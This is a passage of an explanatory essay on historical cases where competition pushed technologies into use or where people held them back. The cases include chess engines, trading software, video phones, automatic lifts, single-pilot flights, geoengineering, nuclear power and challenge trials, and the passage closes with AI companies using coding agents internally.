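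In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards, who won that 32nd final, describes beating the reigning Russian champion in a 2017 event with an opening idea that engines had missed. He thinks such wins became much harder once engines based on neural networks took over, which he says happened in the two years before he wrote. The table suggests that most of the advantage had gone before then, since nine in ten games in the 29th final were already draws. But draws between teams can't show how either team would have done against an engine alone.

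So the human partner probably still helped a little in 2014, made no clear difference in timed games by 2017, and could add very little even in correspondence chess by the early 2020s. This evidence doesn't fully support Gwern's claim that people ended up causing more errors than they caught. A team can always play the engine's move, so the person hurts the team only by making a slip, running short of time or wrongly overruling the engine. All of these happen, but no large tournament has measured whether they outweigh what people still contribute.

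#### Which skills survived, and who fell behind?

The people who did best with engines were often not the best chess players. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) compared the same people's results in tournaments for humans, human-engine teams and engines alone. Chess skill stopped predicting results once engines were involved. Results depended instead on skill at choosing, adjusting and working with engines, which was unrelated or even negatively related to chess skill. This suggests that keeping an expert in charge of an AI system may not help if their expertise is in doing the job without AI.

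Even judging when to rely on which partner may not require a person. Shoresh combined a chess engine with a program trained to imitate human players and found that the pair had considerable potential to do better together. But a network with no chess expertise, which learned by trial and error, was better than an expert at recognising which partner had the advantage.

Correspondence chess players without good computers are at a disadvantage, though it is unclear how large. In *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023), Edwards blames a poor Russian result in the correspondence team championship mainly on sanctions that kept players from buying powerful machines. Yet three of the ten people who shared the 33rd world title were Russian, and that final began in November 2022. Either older computers were good enough to draw, or some players found a way around the sanctions.

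Elite players seem to have lost enthusiasm. Tani reports that the ICCF could find only 15 willing and qualified players for the 17 places in the 34th final, and he proposed postponing the 35th. But entries to the federation's norm tournaments, in which players try to qualify for titles, rose by 6% in 2024. Some players may regret what engines did to the top level, but many others still enjoy the game or want the titles.

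### Where did limits survive?

All of these races had a clear measure of success, such as trading profit, cost per bushel or the result of a game. People could therefore see, usually quickly, that a rival's technology worked. A trading firm knows within a second whether an order succeeded. A farmer has to wait for the harvest, which may be one reason hybrid maize took more than a decade to spread. Correspondence games can last for years, but players can test an engine in an afternoon.

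A lone adopter also gained a lot. The fastest trading firm could take a whole prize, the first farmer with better seed sold at the old price, and the first player with a strong engine could beat opponents who had none. The two-firm example assumed such a gain. These cases show that it can happen, but they don't show how often, because the technology spread in all of them.

Competition removed some human control over trading but not all of it. Programs trade without approval, but people decide in advance which markets they trade in and how much they may risk. Since 2010, US rules have required brokers with direct access to an exchange to check orders automatically against preset limits before sending them. Software makes these checks quickly, and rivals have to make them too, so a firm loses little by complying. Firms also have their own reasons to want limits. In August 2012, the trading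 firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software.

Traditional chess kept a much stricter limit. As Persuasion's *Our Deep Blue Moment* points out, top players learn from engines but may not use them in competitive matches. An engine would help a player enormously, so the rule depends on enforcement. Organisers can search and watch players in a tournament hall, but they could hardly do so when people spend days on each move at home.

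A limit can fail to achieve its purpose, as US farming shows. In the 1930s the government paid farmers to plant fewer acres in order to raise prices. The programme restricted land but not seed, so farmers had even more reason to grow more on each acre, and hybrid seed helped them do it.

The software that won in trading and chess was also very narrow. The ability to negotiate a lease or answer email would not make a trading program faster at sniping or a chess engine better at chess. These races are good evidence that competition can lead people to give up approving each action themselves, but they put no pressure on anyone to build an agent with broad goals.

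## Which workable technologies stalled because buyers or users did not want them?

Early adopters of better technology in trading, farming and chess gained an advantage, but the first owners of video telephones gained very little because they had hardly anyone to call.

People who turn down a technology that works may accept it once it gets cheaper or more reliable, or once the human alternative gets more expensive. Their refusal is permanent if they would still turn down a free version that worked perfectly. Temporary and permanent refusals are hard to tell apart at the time, since sales are low in both cases.

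### The Picturephone

AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network, opened public video-call booths in New York, Chicago and Washington in 1964. A three-minute call cost $16 to $27, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. In 1970 the company launched the Picturephone, a video-call set for offices and homes. Its black-and-white screen was about five inches square. TechSpot's *The world's first commercial video conferencing call took place 50 years ago* (2020) reports that the service began at eight companies in the Pittsburgh area. They paid $150 for installation and $160 a month for 30 minutes of calls. In 2020 dollars, the monthly charge was about $1,057, or $35 a minute.

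AT&T predicted that its Picturephone video-calling service would have 100,000 subscribers by 1975 and a million by 1980. A year after the launch, Pittsburgh had 33 sets. By July 1974 it had five, according to an AT&T account quoted by BizTech (2017). Engadget reports that about 450 sets were in use by 1973. That year AT&T gave up trying to sell the service nationwide, after spending about $500 million on development.

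AT&T says "huge costs" drove business customers away from the Picturephone. A. Michael Noll, who had done market research at AT&T, argues in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) that cost and technology had little to do with its failure. In his view, seeing the other person added little to a phone call and made it worse for some users. NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone* quotes an article in which he described asking lecture audiences about video calls. Some people wanted to see the person they were talking to, but very few wanted to be seen, and a number would have paid extra not to have video. A show of hands is weak evidence, but a video call needs two people who are willing to appear on camera.

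Noll also thought AT&T had misled itself. He wrote that once senior managers commit to a product, a company's market research gets distorted until only the positive findings remain. AT&T's original research had found that businesses mostly wanted to send each other graphics, which fax machines later let them do without video.

High cost and low usefulness can together explain why people refused video. Someone who values it at $5 a month will refuse it at $160 and accept it for free, while someone who dislikes being seen may refuse it at any price. Noll's audiences probably included both kinds of people, and only the second kind would keep refusing however far the price fell.

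The value of a Picturephone also depended on how many other people had one. AT&T offered no long-distance service at launch, so when Pittsburgh had 33 sets, each owner could call at most 32 others. Some people who declined a Picturephone might have wanted one if their colleagues and relatives had owned one too, so the low demand was partly a coordination failure.

AT&T tried again in 1992 with a colour model that used an ordinary telephone line and cost $1,499. Digital Trends reports that the company cut the price by $500 the following year and had given up by 1995. This fits Noll's view but doesn't prove it, because $1,000 was still a lot to pay for a poor picture and few people to call. *Prospects for video telephony*, a reply to Noll, cited trials in which people kept using video phones, and argued that better technology and lower costs were removing the obstacles. It predicted that people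 at home would use video mainly for routine social calls.

That forecast was closer to what happened. Skype began offering free video calls in 2006, and Apple's FaceTime followed in 2010. By then many people had bought laptops and phones with cameras for other reasons, so a video call cost them almost nothing extra and they already had people to call. By 2020 millions of people made video calls every day, and the pandemic had given them another reason to. Video calling therefore took 36 to 50 years after the 1970 launch to become common, depending on what counts as common use.

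Noll's point about being seen still partly holds. People make plenty of calls by voice alone, and many turn their cameras off in meetings. They accepted video as an option for some calls, but AT&T had expected it to replace the ordinary telephone.

### Lifts without attendants

WFDD's *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism* repeats the popular version of this story, in which driverless lifts existed by 1900 but passengers hated them and walked out when they saw no attendant. Then New York's lift attendants went on strike in 1945, and building owners began to see the appeal of driverless lifts.

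Lee Gray, an architectural historian who appears in that programme, gives more weight to the machinery in his own articles. In *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, he explains that the first push-button lifts answered only one call at a time and could stop level with the floor only at fairly low speeds. Passengers had to open and close the doors themselves. These lifts were adequate for a small apartment building, but not for an office tower where hundreds of people arrive at nine o'clock. In 1925 the lift maker Otis completed a system that picked up everyone travelling in the same direction. Passengers still had to work the doors in the version without an attendant, and owners seldom used it in busy buildings.

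Nichols's *The Evolution of Elevators* dates automatic doors to 1948 and the first operatorless lift, in a Dallas office building, to 1950. The 1950 lift must have been the first of the modern kind, since simpler operatorless lifts had existed for decades. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes a patent application from May 1950 in which an Otis construction supervisor called operatorless lifts "not practical in office buildings" with heavy traffic. He proposed that one attendant at a control desk watch the lifts on closed-circuit television and press the buttons remotely.

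Otis soon said it had made self-service practical in busy offices "for the first time", with an installation in an Illinois insurance building described in Time's *Goods & Services*. The system cost only 2.5% more to install than lifts with attendants. Fear therefore can't explain why the owners of busy buildings didn't buy automatic lifts for most of the half-century before 1950, because no suitable ones were available.

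#### Were passengers afraid?

Fear better explains what happened next. In 1954 Westinghouse introduced a lift with a recorded voice that told passengers to press a button or let go of the door, and Otis introduced its own version a year later. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes The New Yorker's report that attendants would run most of the new automatic lifts until owners were convinced that tenants had "become brave enough" to press the buttons themselves. This is good evidence from the time that some owners paid people to operate lifts that didn't need an operator, but it doesn't show how many owners did so or for how long.

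Lift attendants disappeared slowly. The U.S. Census Bureau counted about 97,000 operators in 1950, 77,000 in 1960 and 37,000 in 1970. Passengers' nervousness could have caused some of this delay, but so could the cost of replacing lifts that still worked. The 2.5% premium applied only to owners who were buying new lifts anyway.

The Empire State Building shows how large that cost was. *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction*, Real Time 1960s' digest of news from November 1963, reports that the building's managers planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts, or about $34,000 each. They expected to dismiss 65 of the 100 attendants and recover the money within five years, which implies savings of at least $400,000 a year, or about $6,150 for each job. In 1927 an Otis employee had estimated that running two lifts around the clock took four attendants, at about $1,000 a year each. Consumer prices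 rose by roughly three-quarters between the two estimates, so the real saving from removing an attendant had more than tripled. The estimates may not cover the same expenses, but the difference is large enough to suggest that rising labour costs made replacing attendants much more attractive.

#### Did the strike matter?

The 1945 strike gave owners a reason to want automatic lifts. Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945) reported that 11,000 lift operators and maintenance workers walked out of 975 Manhattan office buildings, and that the strike disrupted business in at least 1,575. But the lifts that could replace attendants in busy offices came about five years later, and the United States had more attendants in 1950 than in 1940. The strike may have encouraged manufacturers to develop those lifts sooner, though the timing alone is weak evidence of that.

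The attendants' bargaining power did not save their jobs. Their number in New York City fell from over 24,000 in 1950 to 11,000 in 1970, according to Freeman's *A Useful and Remunerative Job* (2021). Their union won severance pay, pensions and retraining for some of them.

Passengers had even less power, because they didn't own the lifts. Landlord v. Tenant's *Landlord Can Switch to Automatic Elevators* describes a New York case in which tenants opposed their landlord's request to replace two manually operated lifts because they thought the building would be less secure. The landlord offered a doorman who could watch the lifts on camera, and the state housing agency ruled in the landlord's favour. The 1963 digest mentions a similar worry among young women who wouldn't board an empty lift alone. Both groups seem to have feared strangers more than machinery. The attendant had also been a kind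 of guard, and owners could use cameras for that part of the job.

The switch to self-service lifts was delayed for two to three decades after 1950, and some owners took even longer. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City installed its first fully self-service lifts in 1979, according to its *From The Vault Elevator Operators At The Bank*. Fear probably explains a few years of the delay in new buildings, and the cost of replacing old lifts probably explains much of the rest. A few lifts still have attendants, but the general refusal of self-service lifts was temporary.

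### Airliners with fewer pilots

Large airliners fly with at least two pilots. The aviation magazine FLYER describes two proposals to reduce that number. The first would leave one pilot at the controls for part of the flight, such as the cruise, while the other pilot rests. The second would have only one pilot for the entire flight. Long flights carry extra pilots so that everyone can rest, so even the first proposal could save airlines a good deal of money.

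Manufacturers and airlines have the clearest interest in single-pilot flying. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cited the industry's needs and progress in automation as reasons for studying it. AFM's *European Regulator Halts Single Pilot Certification Efforts Amid Safety and Technology Concerns* (2025) predicts that Airbus will continue its own research despite the regulator's pause.

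Pilots' organisations oppose both versions. The international federation IFALPA argues that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer but can't make up for a missing pilot. Pilots would also lose jobs, which gives them a reason to object even to a safe design. But the study that EASA commissioned from the Dutch and German aerospace centres supports their main argument, at least for existing aircraft (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs*, 2025). AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that, with current cockpits, safety equal to that of a two-pilot crew "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". The unresolved risks include a lone pilot falling ill or getting drowsy, and mistakes that a second pilot would have caught.

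Passengers haven't been able to accept or reject the idea by buying tickets, because no airline can offer such a flight. Even if airlines could, sales might reveal little about what passengers want. People usually choose a flight by price and schedule, and few would know how many pilots were at the controls over the Atlantic unless the airline had to tell them.

#### Is this a failure of demand or of safety?

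The main obstacle is that nobody has shown flying with one pilot to be as safe as flying with two, though the finding doesn't show that it is more dangerous. Flight records alone could hardly settle the question, because accidents are so rare. Suppose that one in five million two-pilot flights ends in a fatal accident. Even if flights with one pilot had none, it would take about 15 million of them to be 95% confident that their rate was no higher. Regulators therefore have to rely on simulators and on analysis of what could go wrong.

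EASA's standard is also stricter than the one a business would choose for itself. An airline that applied the break-even rule to its pilots might accept slightly more risk in return for much lower costs, but a requirement of equal safety rules that out, however large the savings. Single-pilot flying is therefore more like nuclear power, which also had willing backers, than like the Picturephone.

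EASA has presented its refusal to allow reduced crews as temporary. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that in January 2025 the agency moved its decision from 2027 to 2030. In June it paused work on new rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists what cockpits must be able to do before the agency will reconsider, which is to manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, detect security threats and provide automatic backups. A later AFM headline, *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025), makes the refusal sound more final than these conditions suggest. Manufacturers could eventually build all of these features. Many older airliners also carried a flight engineer, whom later designs made unnecessary. Nobody can yet say when or whether the delay will end.

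### What ends a refusal?

Video calls and automatic lifts fit the hypothesis that lack of demand often postpones a technology until price, reliability or labour costs change. Free calls on devices that people already owned did more to spread video calling than two decades of marketing by AT&T. Automatic lifts spread as attendants became more expensive and automatic models could handle a morning rush. Both technologies spread without people having to decide that they liked being on camera or riding without an attendant, although familiarity probably helped.

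Two cases can't establish the hypothesis. People still tell stories about early video phones and nervous lift passengers partly because the technologies eventually became common. Products that buyers rejected for good are easier to forget, so well-known examples make refusal look more temporary than it is. A fairer test would take every product of a certain kind that worked at launch but sold badly, and count how many later became common.

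Lifts are also an extreme case of a machine replacing people completely. Quartz's *Over the last 60 years automation has totally eliminated just one US occupation* reports that the economist James Bessen looked at the 270 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census and found that automation had since eliminated only one, the lift operator. In most jobs, people kept some of the work.

If the hypothesis is right, why people refuse a technology should help predict how long they refuse it. Doubts about an AI agent's reliability could fade much faster than doubts about lifts did, because a software company can replace an old model overnight, while a landlord had to rebuild the lift. Agents that negotiate with shops and airlines may take longer to catch on because, like a Picturephone, they are useful only if others will deal with them.

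A wish to stay in charge may last longer, but even a lasting objection may apply only to some uses. Someone who never wants to appear on camera at breakfast may still video-call their grandchildren, and someone who insists on choosing their own holiday may be happy to let an agent claim the refund for a cancelled flight.

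## Which technologies were held back although someone stood to gain from them?

The Picturephone stalled because few people wanted one, but nuclear power has had willing builders and customers since the 1950s. Some countries have still banned it, and others have made new plants too expensive to build. Cases like this are a harder test for the claim that competition brings useful technologies into use regardless of what people prefer.

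The research group AI Impacts has been collecting such cases in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project defines a resisted temptation as a case where an actor might have expected to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it because it would harm others. A firm that rejects a product to avoid its own losses doesn't count.

The group found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then chose promising ones to study. This method can show that restraint is possible, but not how common it is, because the researchers were looking for technologies that someone had held back. Jeffrey Heninger investigated the three cases in the table. The table's rough values come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

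| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value given up | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries, global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups oppose the experiments that have to come first |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition, accidents and political decisions |
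| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies, ethics review boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic | Boards get blamed for harm but not for delay |

### Geoengineering

Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate. The most discussed method is to put fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect some sunlight back into space. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost of this method at $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the estimated benefit. Possible side effects include damage to the ozone layer, shifts in rainfall and dependence on the technology.

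AI Impacts considers these risks much smaller than those of letting the climate keep warming. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025) are more worried and warn that geoengineering could create new ecological and security threats. A country that opposes geoengineering because it fears for its own rainfall is also partly protecting itself, so geoengineering doesn't fully fit the project's definition.

For decades, climate scientists treated the use of particles to limit warming as a taboo subject and published only one or two papers on it a year. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, published a paper on it. By 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 a year.

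Geoengineering is still very difficult to test outdoors. Most climate scientists oppose it, according to AI Impacts. Climate scientists also write the reports of the IPCC, the United Nations' climate panel, and these reports don't recommend experiments. Government funders seem to follow the reports and the advice of local scientists, so they rarely pay for the research.

When a team does propose an experiment, environmental groups campaign against it. Between 2010 and 2023, two teams tried to run outdoor experiments on stratospheric particles, and neither succeeded. A Harvard-led team planned a flight in northern Sweden in 2021 to test its equipment without releasing any particles. It shelved the flight after objections from Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people. The other team, which was British, cancelled its balloon test in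 2012. Opposition explains less of that decision, because the lead scientist blamed a conflict of interest over a patent application.

Blocking experiments on a technology also blocks its deployment. Large countries are unwilling to use geoengineering before outdoor tests have measured its effects and risks, and opponents object to the tests partly because nobody has shown that the method is safe. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) points out that this evidence is missing because opponents have prevented even small experiments.

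AI Impacts finds two other common explanations for why geoengineering has been held back less convincing. One is that it would give countries an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. But countries already do less to limit warming than their own interests would justify, so it is unclear how much less they would do with that excuse. The other is that no international body exists to settle disputes over how much to cool the planet, but large countries often act in their own interest when international law is unclear.

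The lack of research is better evidence of restraint than the lack of deployment. Particles would cool the planet within months or years, so a country can wait to release them until warming does more damage, and Korzekwa isn't surprised that none has started. But without research, a country won't know whether the method works when it needs it. Lazard and colleagues report that interest is growing as the effects of climate change worsen, so this refusal may be temporary too.

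### Nuclear power

A companion study from AI Impacts, also titled *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), compares how countries have treated nuclear power. In the United States, opposition began with local campaigns, such as the protests that stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s. These campaigns grew into national organisations. They never defeated nuclear power outright in national politics, but federal regulators kept tightening safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction.

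Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. US companies have completed only two reactors started after 1978, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. That project took almost 17 years from the first permit application and cost more than $28 billion, according to Reason's *The Political Sabotage of Nuclear Power*. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island happened in 1979, so it can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

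AI Impacts is unsure whether activists deliberately used regulation to make nuclear power expensive or whether regulators just had too little reason to care if anyone built plants. Regulation may not be the only thing that held nuclear power back. US electricity demand grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities needed fewer new plants of any kind.

#### How stopping construction keeps costs high

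Technologies usually get cheaper as producers gain experience. A common rule of thumb is

cost = c × x^(−b)

where c is the cost at the start, x is how many times total output has grown since then, and b is how quickly producers learn. Each time total output doubles, the cost falls by the same percentage. With b equal to 0.32, the fall is about 20%.

Suppose a plant costs $4,000 per kilowatt and new safety rules raise that to $6,000. If companies keep building until total capacity has doubled three times, experience brings the cost down to about $3,070, even with the rules in force. If the rules make companies stop building, the cost stays at $6,000, which then becomes a reason not to build.

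Korzekwa argues that something like this happened. Reactor construction costs in France and the United States fell in the usual way until about 1970 and then began to rise. France kept building reactors, but its costs still rose, though more gradually, so lost practice can't explain the whole increase. Stricter rules or more complicated plants must have outweighed whatever French builders learned. South Korea was an exception, and its construction costs are about a quarter of American ones.

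The slowdown may have spread beyond the countries that caused it. In *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, Heninger argues that American rules held back nuclear research worldwide, and that countries still build designs from before 1970. He overstates how old the designs are, since regulators first certified the Vogtle reactors' design in the 2000s, but that basic type of reactor does date from the 1950s.

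#### Why did countries make different choices?

After the 1973 oil crisis, the French government announced a huge programme to build nuclear plants, without public or parliamentary debate. Protesters had much less success there than elsewhere, and nuclear plants came to produce about 70% of the country's electricity.

In Italy, 70–80% of voters took the anti-nuclear side in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its nuclear plants by 1990. A later government wanted to build new ones, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011, soon after the Fukushima accident in Japan. In Germany, opponents gained influence through the Greens, who in 1998 joined a national government that decided to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government reversed that decision, then returned to the phase-out after Fukushima, and Germany closed its last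 plants in April 2023.

Nuclear accidents clearly mattered, and Lovering and Hobbs Baker (2021) report that opinion surveys over the years link public opposition largely to the most prominent ones. But people in France saw the same accidents on the news. The difference seems to be that Italian and German opponents had a vote or a coalition partner to act through. Deciding without the public can also backfire. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, Lovering describes how a nuclear plant that Ferdinand Marcos pushed through in the Philippines, which never produced any electricity, became a symbol of his regime's corruption.

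AI Impacts cites an estimate that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, and caused 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The benefits, less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth only about $0.2 billion. But the extra operating cost comes to about $20 a year per German, so it is easy to overlook in a debate about meltdowns.

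### Human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect healthy volunteers, for example to test a vaccine. This can be much faster than an ordinary large vaccine trial, in which researchers recruit tens of thousands of people and wait for enough of them to catch the disease by chance. But challenge trials are rare. Korzekwa counts at least 60 worldwide between 1970 and 2018, or a little more than one a year.

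AI Impacts blames the incentives of institutional review boards, the committees that must approve research on people. American boards in their current form date from a 1974 law. The Hastings Center's *National Research Act at 50* describes that law as a direct response to the Tuskegee syphilis study, in which government researchers left Black men untreated for decades to observe the disease.

A board that approves a trial in which a volunteer dies can expect public blame, but if it rejects a trial that would have saved thousands of people, hardly anyone will know who they were. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, reports that British researchers set the maximum risk of death for Covid volunteers at 1 in 250,000. With 100 volunteers at that risk, the chance that anyone dies is about 1 in 2,500. If the trial brought a vaccine forward by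 a month, it might save thousands of lives, so its expected benefit is very large. But a board member who gets no credit for those lives still has a reason to vote no.

Regulators have given institutions more to fear by halting their research. *Astralcodexten IRB history error* recounts that US officials shut down research at several institutions between 1998 and 2000, and stopped studies at Johns Hopkins University in 2001 after a volunteer in an asthma study died.

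#### Did review boards hold back Covid vaccines?

The Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that challenge trials would have brought Covid vaccines to approval one to eight months sooner and saved between 720,000 and 5.76 million years of life. The upper figure is eight times the lower one, so the estimate appears to assume 720,000 years of life saved for each month gained. If so, the total depends entirely on how much sooner the trials would have led to approval.

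Rosenheck's history suggests that human challenge trials, in which volunteers are deliberately infected, would have sped up the first Covid vaccines very little. Before starting, researchers had to make a suitable strain of the virus, find secure facilities and work out a safe dose, which experts thought would take from a few months to more than a year. The US government was also spending over $18 billion on testing and manufacturing vaccines, and the virus was spreading so widely that ordinary trials produced results quickly. Pfizer and Moderna began their large trials in July 2020 and had US authorisation by December.

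Other organisations did prepare challenge trials. Johnson & Johnson was behind its rivals and feared that the virus might become too rare for an ordinary trial, so it paid for a strain. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ordered one too, but neither strain was ready in time to help. In Britain, the government put £33.6 million into a programme that infected its first volunteers in March 2021, about a year after scientists began discussing the idea.

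Ethics and reputation also affected these decisions. NIH leaders mentioned ethical problems from the start, and a volunteer's death could have damaged public trust in vaccines. More enthusiasm in March 2020 might have saved some months. But the British programme took a year even with government support, so caution at the NIH can't explain most of the delay. The overall rarity of challenge trials supports AI Impacts' argument better than the Covid case does, although that rarity may also have left researchers less prepared to run one in 2020.

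### Was anyone really tempted?

The value at stake in all three cases is large, but much of it would have gone to people who had no say in the decision. Value capture is the share of a technology's benefit that the actor who builds or adopts it can keep. If that share is small, the actor may turn down a technology worth trillions to the world without losing much.

None of the actors that might have gained from geoengineering was turning down anything close to a trillion dollars. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain around $10 billion a year, at most 1% of the global benefit. A coastal city could protect itself with sea walls for a similar price or less. The largest oil companies earn $10–25 billion a year and might want to use geoengineering to protect their business from climate policy, but they would risk a backlash in important markets.

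The American nuclear case is weaker still. AI Impacts puts the cost of electricity from a new US plant at $150 per megawatt-hour. Construction accounts for about 80% of that, so the total would be $60 at South Korean construction prices. Its final estimate is that nuclear power would save $20 per megawatt-hour compared with coal. Replacing coal with nuclear power for a fifth of the country's four billion megawatt-hours a year would directly save $16 billion, or about 4% of electricity sales.

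Replacing that coal would also avoid $30 billion in climate damage and 20,000 early deaths a year, but a power company couldn't charge anyone for those benefits. The direct saving from nuclear is close to zero when compared with natural gas, which replaced much of America's coal after 2010, so a company choosing between the two had little reason to fight the regulators.

Vaccine makers may not have gained much from speed either. Korzekwa notes that demand for vaccines wasn't changing quickly, so a company that was two months faster might have sold about as many doses. He concedes that uncertainty about who could capture the value is the biggest reason to doubt that these cases show strong resistance to temptation. The temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

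He also has a partial reply. Tens of billions of dollars are still a strong incentive, and drug companies spend billions a year on trials they would like to shorten. Governments also pay for benefits that nobody can sell. They have subsidised solar panels, for example, so they should have been tempted by cleaner air and earlier vaccines. This reply works best for governments that gave up nuclear power, because they knew roughly what they were losing. It doesn't show that private firms will hold back when they can keep most of the gain.

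A country that tries geoengineering, or a board that approves a challenge trial, takes the blame if something goes wrong, while most of the benefit goes to others, so self-interest holds these technologies back. In the two-firm example, self-interest helped the technology spread because each firm kept the gain from dropping human approval and its rival bore much of the loss.

### How many technologies stalled for other reasons?

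Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, has compiled a much longer list of about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he says many need much more investigation. His essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives several explanations for them. The last column of the table compares each explanation with AI Impacts' narrower definition.

| Maas's explanation | Example | Did an actor give up a gain to spare others? |
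|---|---|---|
| Nobody saw the opportunity | The flying shuttle reached weaving in 1733, after about 5,000 years | No |
| Inventors and investors misunderstood the law | English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries, wrongly believing Parliament had banned them | No, they feared the law |
| Local tastes | Electric cars lost favour in the United States in the early 1900s | No |
| Orders from the top | Japan's shoguns restricted firearms for 250 years | Doubtful, since rulers benefit from disarming rivals |
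| Political or bureaucratic infighting | India's nuclear weapons programme suffered delays | No |
| Earlier investment in something else | Computer hardware favoured other approaches to AI over neural networks | No |
| Concern about risks, and treaty commitments | The United States gave up several exotic nuclear delivery systems | Partly |

Only the last explanation describes something close to resisting a temptation, and it also covers some weapons that states had selfish reasons to reject. The nuclear-powered aircraft was expensive and could have crashed on the country that built it. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered also ended without a bomb. That is impressive, but self-interest may have played a part, because a bomb can make its owner a target.

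The electric car is the most disputed example. Maas writes that electric cars held an equal share of the US market in the 1900s but lost it because drivers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better for touring. Gietelink Oldenziel considers this very implausible. He argues that batteries improved about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, so the early ones must have been a serious handicap. Someone replied in the same discussion that the causes are hard to separate. People saw electric cars as feminine partly because they made shorter trips and didn't need cranking by hand, and if the cars had been more popular, they might have attracted more investment in batteries. That is possible, but a short range would have put off many buyers even if they hadn't seen the cars as feminine.

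Maas accepts that some technologies on his list stalled because people believed they were unworkable, too expensive or redundant. He argues that researchers also overlook real cases of restraint. Abandoned weapons are less well known than those that were built because their plans sit in archives, and historians may assume that a state gave up on a technology because it could never have worked. The list probably errs in both directions, so the number of cases is weak evidence of how often restraint succeeds.

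*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) raises a different objection, that few of these technologies could have transformed a whole economy. Its closest comparison is the machinery of the Industrial Revolution, which England tried and failed to keep from spreading abroad. The paper finds no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay such technologies. Heninger partly answers this objection in a later essay. England was trying to stop others from copying its machinery, and he argues that copying is much harder to prevent than invention, because copiers already know that the technology works and how to build it.

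### What did the brakes depend on?

Opponents of nuclear power had a visible target, because a plant occupies a known site for years before it produces any electricity. Residents can organise and inspectors can visit. Outdoor geoengineering experiments are smaller, but researchers usually need permission and announce them in advance. Without that visibility, even a strong norm can fail, as it did when the Soviet Union signed a treaty against biological weapons and then kept developing them in secret. Korzekwa expects the same problem with data centres, whose purpose is hard to tell from outside, and *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI as chips spread.

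The taboo on geoengineering research depended on a small expert community. A few hundred people who review each other's papers and advise the same funders can keep a subject off the agenda without any law. But in a community that small, one respected member was also able to break the taboo, and within three years the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold. Opposition to outdoor experiments lasted longer because campaigners outside the field supported it.

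Nuclear power and challenge trials both needed regulators' permission. A company can't legally run a reactor without a licence or sell a vaccine without approval, so a regulator can stop it by doing nothing. Korzekwa thinks a drug company that infected volunteers against the rules would have lost its standing in medicine and might not have survived. Regulators only have authority within their own territory, though. Russia and China approved Covid vaccines before Western countries did. Heninger says those vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West, where the stricter rules applied.

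Restraints on a technology can weaken after decades when a buyer appears who can keep more of the benefit. Technology companies need large amounts of electricity for data centres, and Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) lists them among the main backers of a nuclear revival in the United States. They stand to gain far more from a reliable supply than a household would from a slightly lower bill. Towns near the new plants may get little direct economic benefit, and the paper warns that their opposition could still cause problems for the projects.

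## Who builds autonomous agents if ordinary users do not ask for them?

An AI company has a reason to build autonomous agents even if it never sells one, because they could speed up its own research and it would keep much of the benefit. A drug company, by comparison, keeps only a small part of the benefit of bringing a vaccine forward by a month. Investors and armed forces can also pay for agents that few people ask for, and training may make AI systems more like agents without anyone asking for it.

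### AI companies as their own customers

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower, since developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

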